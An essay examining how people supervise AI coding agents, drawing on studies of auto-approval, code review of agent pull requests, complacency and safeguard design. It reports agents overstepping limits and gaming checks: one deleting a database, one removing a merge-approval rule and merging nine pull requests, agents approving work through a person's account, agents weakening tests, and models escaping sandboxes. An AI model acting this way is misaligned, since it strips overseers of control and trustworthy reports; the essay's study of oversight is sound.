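The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and stop the systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. It also mentions that the people overseeing a system may come to rely on it too much. But it doesn't prescribe permission modes for coding agents, and a developer who uses one to maintain a shop's website would not normally be running a high-risk system.

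A law requiring a person to approve every action by an agent could easily make things worse. It would force tools back to the arrangement in which testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, and it would lead more people to use bypass mode. A better law would require a result, such as blocking a minimum share of dangerous actions in an independent test, or restrict access directly, for example by making hosting companies limit new keys by default. Vendors could then replace approval prompts with something better without breaking the law.

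## Whether supervision and code review last as agents improve

If skeptics adopt safeguards only because agents make mistakes, they may drop those safeguards as agents improve. The evidence fits this prediction fairly well for permission prompts but is mixed for code review. At one company that kept good records, people now review a much smaller share of the code, but open-source projects have become less willing to merge agents' work unread.

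### How experienced users supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest study of how supervision changes with experience, covering millions of interactions. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent work without stopping for permission, in about 20% of sessions. Users who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

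Interruptions also rose with experience. Users with about ten sessions stopped the agent in 5% of turns, while experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is the agent's work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents. Newcomers check each action in advance and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, since someone who has watched an agent for hundreds of sessions can probably better tell when it is making a mistake.

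The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that people supervise less. Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user had already got enough help. The Decoder summarized the study as showing that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. An interruption can also come too late, because the agent has already started work. The PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds.

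Individual users may not have changed. Each point on Anthropic's curve pools everyone who had reached that number of sessions, so the people at 750 sessions are a small subset of those at ten. The study counted only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and it was published on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions was an unusually heavy user, averaging about five a day.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 new users always auto-approve, the other 80 never do, and nobody changes. If the first group is 2.7 times as likely to reach 750 sessions, the share who auto-approve will rise from 20% of new users to 40% of those who reach 750 sessions, even though nobody's trust has grown. That gap is believable, because people who let agents run unattended can easily start more sessions. Comparing each user's early sessions with their later ones would show whether individual users auto-approve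 more over time or whether those who already auto-approve are more likely to keep using the agent.

Claude Code defaulted to manual approval at the time, so some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people who already wanted it but took a while to find the setting. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more interruptions.

Other figures from Anthropic suggest that users are checking less. When auto mode launched in March 2026, users were approving 93% of permission prompts, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. By August they were approving 97%, which means the rejection rate had more than halved. Anthropic also reported that the share of users with a rule letting shell commands run without a prompt was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Better agents could explain both trends, since they would propose fewer bad commands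 that users need to reject. But better agents can't explain why the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected dangerous commands less often as a session went on.

The February study also covered agents that customers had built on Claude. A model classified 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message). An estimated 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, 73% had a person involved in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits, because the model sometimes detected a person where there was none. Involvement was lower on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%), although mistakes on complex tasks are probably harder to spot. These figures cover a single period, so they can't show whether safeguards are becoming more or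 less common.

### Who reads agents' code

Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* reports that 96% of more than 1,100 developers surveyed don't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always check it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it benefits if this gap looks alarming, and some of the other 52% may check nearly everything.

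Experienced developers can sound much stricter about supervision. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 of them at work and surveyed another 99. They found that these developers planned before letting agents write code and validated the results. But the researchers deliberately recruited people likely to be having some success with AI, and agents have improved a lot since the study ended in October 2025.

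GitHub records avoid the problems of self-reporting, but they are easy to misread. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found that 61% had no review. Of those reviewed, 59% had reviews only from other AI systems and 10% only from people.

This may be because projects that review little use more agents, rather than because human review is collapsing. Duma and colleagues compared agents' pull requests with people's in the same projects and found that a person had taken part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the people's. The reviewers' comments differed, however, with instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed test, making up 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests and 2% on people's.

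Open-source projects have become more careful with agents' code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) draws on the full history of 2,860 projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' pull requests that these projects merged had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for people's pull requests. The typical time from opening an agent's pull request to merging it rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours, compared with about eight hours for a person's.

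That is strong evidence against a general shift towards merging agents' code without reading it. It is less informative about how independent the review is. The first row of the table is higher than the figures for February because the table gives averages across projects for the whole period.

| Who reviewed the merged pull request | Agent's work | Person's work |
|---|---|---|
| No person | 34.5% | 30.5% |
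| Only the person who submitted it | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether the second row counts as independent review depends on who is considered the author. The developer who started the agent is an independent reviewer if the agent is the author, but is reviewing their own work if the agent is only a tool. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this choice determines whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's. For catching a misunderstanding, treating the agent as a tool seems more accurate, because a developer who gave it a mistaken instruction may well read the result with the same mistake in mind.

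Individual reviewers seem to have become more lenient toward agents' code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in the first seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's first reviews and their last. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

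The researchers think habit explains this better than justified trust, but they did not measure whether the agents' code was improving. If it was, reviewers should have approved more and found less to comment on. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up using the same data, found no clear decline in four measures of how informative the comments were, including how often they referred to particular pieces of code. Reviewers apparently found less to comment on, but their comments remained about as useful as before.

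These findings can be consistent with the growth in review coverage, because a project can have someone review every pull request while each reviewer checks less carefully. The periods studied also barely overlap.

Other evidence also suggests that people scrutinize agents' work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The five projects examined in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) merged only 12% of agents' pull requests that lacked an outside approval, compared with 61% of people's. Most of that gap came from people merging their own unapproved work.

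### What happened at two companies

Companies may behave differently from open-source projects, because their developers have targets to meet. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company met this target in April 2026. By then the volume of pull requests had tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half.

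The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

People reviewed more pull requests than before, even though the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. People reviewed roughly 211 of those, up from 89, and commented on about 65, up from 39, but roughly 99 had no human review, up from 11. Much of the change therefore came from a shortage of reviewers, which can erode a review norm even if trust in agents doesn't increase.

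AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to review, measured from the first human review to the merge. That interval includes waiting time, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading.

The share of the company's pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written changes didn't lead to noticeably more bug fixes in the following two weeks. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would miss a security hole that nobody has found yet. There is much better evidence on how many changes people review than on how many serious defects they miss.

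AI reviewers may make up for some of the lost human attention, but probably not all. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

Changes can also continue to meet a review rule after people stop doing the reviewing. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a London startup with three engineers that required every change to have an approval from someone other than its author. In the first half of October 2026, all 263 changes that reached the main version of the product, excluding routine updates by a bot, met this rule. But 71 of them (27%) relied entirely on an approval that an AI agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions personally and left others to the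 agents, but kept no record of which.

The startup had adopted the rule because prospective clients wanted to know how it protected their documents and because it was preparing for an audit. This is a case of people following the same practice for different reasons. An auditor wants evidence that a second person considered each change, but the software only required a second account.

### Why attention fades

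Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor a system less closely because it usually works. To measure it properly, researchers need to know how many faults there were to find, and in real projects they rarely know this.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting the faults. They had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed the automatic checks, and in two it passed the checks but contained a hidden defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

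Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there were results, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Advanced programmers did better than beginners, but people with more experience of AI agents did no better than people with less.

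The clearest sign of complacency is the effect of task order. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. A single success seems to have made them relax. The second group had only six people, and the difference only just reached statistical significance, so the true gap could be much narrower. Most participants were also intermediate programmers with nothing of their own at stake.

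Experienced developers do not always review code carefully, however. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports that a confidently worded summary led one to skip careful review.

While complacency affects how closely a person looks, normalization of deviance affects what a whole group regards as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term for organisations that break their own safety rules without consequences and come to treat the breach as normal. Her best-known case is the space shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had damaged seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more tolerable, until a seal failed in January 1986 and seven people died.

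The security researcher Johann Rehberger has applied the idea of normalization of deviance to AI. Willison (2025) worries that nobody will take prompt injection seriously until it causes a headline-grabbing loss, and says in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* that Rehberger's essay addresses this worry. A team that runs its agents in bypass mode for six months without an accident could easily conclude that the mode is safe, when the team may only have been lucky.

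There is less evidence for this among developers than for complacency. The UK AI Security Institute looks like an example, because it left internet access open and did not revisit that decision. But groups can evidently correct a bad habit before a disaster forces them to. Manji's startup tightened its rules during the same months that its agents were doing more of the work, and open-source projects went from merging most agent code unread to reviewing nearly all of it.

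### Safeguards that work unwatched

Users can gradually stop paying attention without deciding to, whereas a sandbox stays on until someone turns it off. An employer can also check the settings to see whether a sandbox is on, but can't see whether anyone read a pull request. The table compares what happens when people stop paying attention.

| Safeguard | If nobody pays attention |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | Still confines the agent |
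| Restricted credentials | Still block actions the key doesn't allow |
| Automated action check | Still blocks most dangerous actions |
| Delay before a deletion takes effect | Fails unless someone notices in time |
| Required approval before merging | Still demands an approval, but not a careful reading |
| Permission prompt | The user approves out of habit |
| Session log | Still records everything, but nobody looks |

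Willison, who distrusts safeguards that rely on AI, nevertheless accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions constantly.

Even the safeguards in the first three rows need some upkeep. A sandbox that held last year's agents may not hold this year's. Resilient Cyber describes research by the AI Security Institute and others in which advanced models reliably escaped from sandboxes with common configuration mistakes and succeeded at some harder escapes about 40% of the time. They escaped more often when given more computing power. Someone has to retest the sandbox when a new model arrives, but this takes one person every few months rather than every developer all day.

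Automatic safeguards also have to be ones that the agent can't change. At Manji's startup, agents worked through an account that could change the rules for merging. On 25 September, one agent session applied the approval rule to administrators, and about an hour later another removed it. The second session and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring the rule. Manji also counted 45 standing corrections that the team had written for its agents, and only three were fully enforced by a technical mechanism.

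### When dropping a check makes sense

Dropping a check that takes time and almost never finds anything may be the right decision rather than carelessness, and developers seem to choose where to look. Agarwal and colleagues found that, among projects that merged some work without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. Developers in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* likewise focused their checks where skipping one would do the most harm. Leaving changes to tests unreviewed is riskier than it looks, though, because an agent that weakens a test can make faulty code pass.

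The earlier cost test can be applied to a single review. Let r be the cost of the review, d the chance that a change contains a serious defect, e the chance that the reviewer catches it, and L the loss if it escapes. The review is worth doing if

r < d × e × L

which means that d must be above r / (e × L).

Suppose a careful review takes 15 minutes of a developer's time at $100 an hour, so its cost, r, is $25, and that the reviewer catches 39% of serious defects, the rate in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

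| Loss if the defect escapes | Review pays if serious defects occur in more than |
|---|---|
| $500 | 1 in 8 changes |
| $8,000 | 1 in 125 changes |
| $100,000 | 1 in 1,560 changes |

A developer working on a personal website, where a bad bug costs a few hundred dollars, can reasonably stop reviewing an agent's work even if the agent is quite unreliable, but someone working on a payment system should keep reviewing the work of even a very good agent.

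A quick skim can be worse value than a careful review. If a serious defect costs $8,000, a five-minute skim that catches only 9% of such defects pays for itself only when more than 1 in 86 changes has one. The skim also leaves an approval on record, which may persuade colleagues that they don't need to look at the change themselves.

A developer usually doesn't know how often review will catch a serious defect. A reviewer who finds nothing may be reading good code or may be missing the defects. If a serious defect causes an $8,000 loss, a $25 review pays for itself if it catches at least one in every 320 changes. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, the reviewer would need about 960 reviews in a row without a catch, which would take around eight months at six reviews per working day. Most people who drop a check because it never finds anything are therefore acting on too little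 evidence, even if they turn out to be right.

A sensible compromise would be to read carefully a random tenth of routine changes and every change to sensitive code. This costs an average of $2.50 per routine change and gives the team some warning if the agent gets worse. Reviewers should test the sampled changes as well as read them. Both of Manji's engineers said that review had mattered when they checked a change against something outside the code, such as real data. One found a test that failed in three of five runs on their own machine, although the automatic checks had passed.

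Giving a more reliable agent more access can also make review worth its cost again. Suppose an agent improves from one serious defect in 100 changes to one in 1,000. Where a defect costs $8,000, the average loss falls to $8 per change, so a team can drop a $25 review. If the team then lets the agent change a payment system where a defect costs $100,000, the average loss is $100 per change, and the team should keep the review there.
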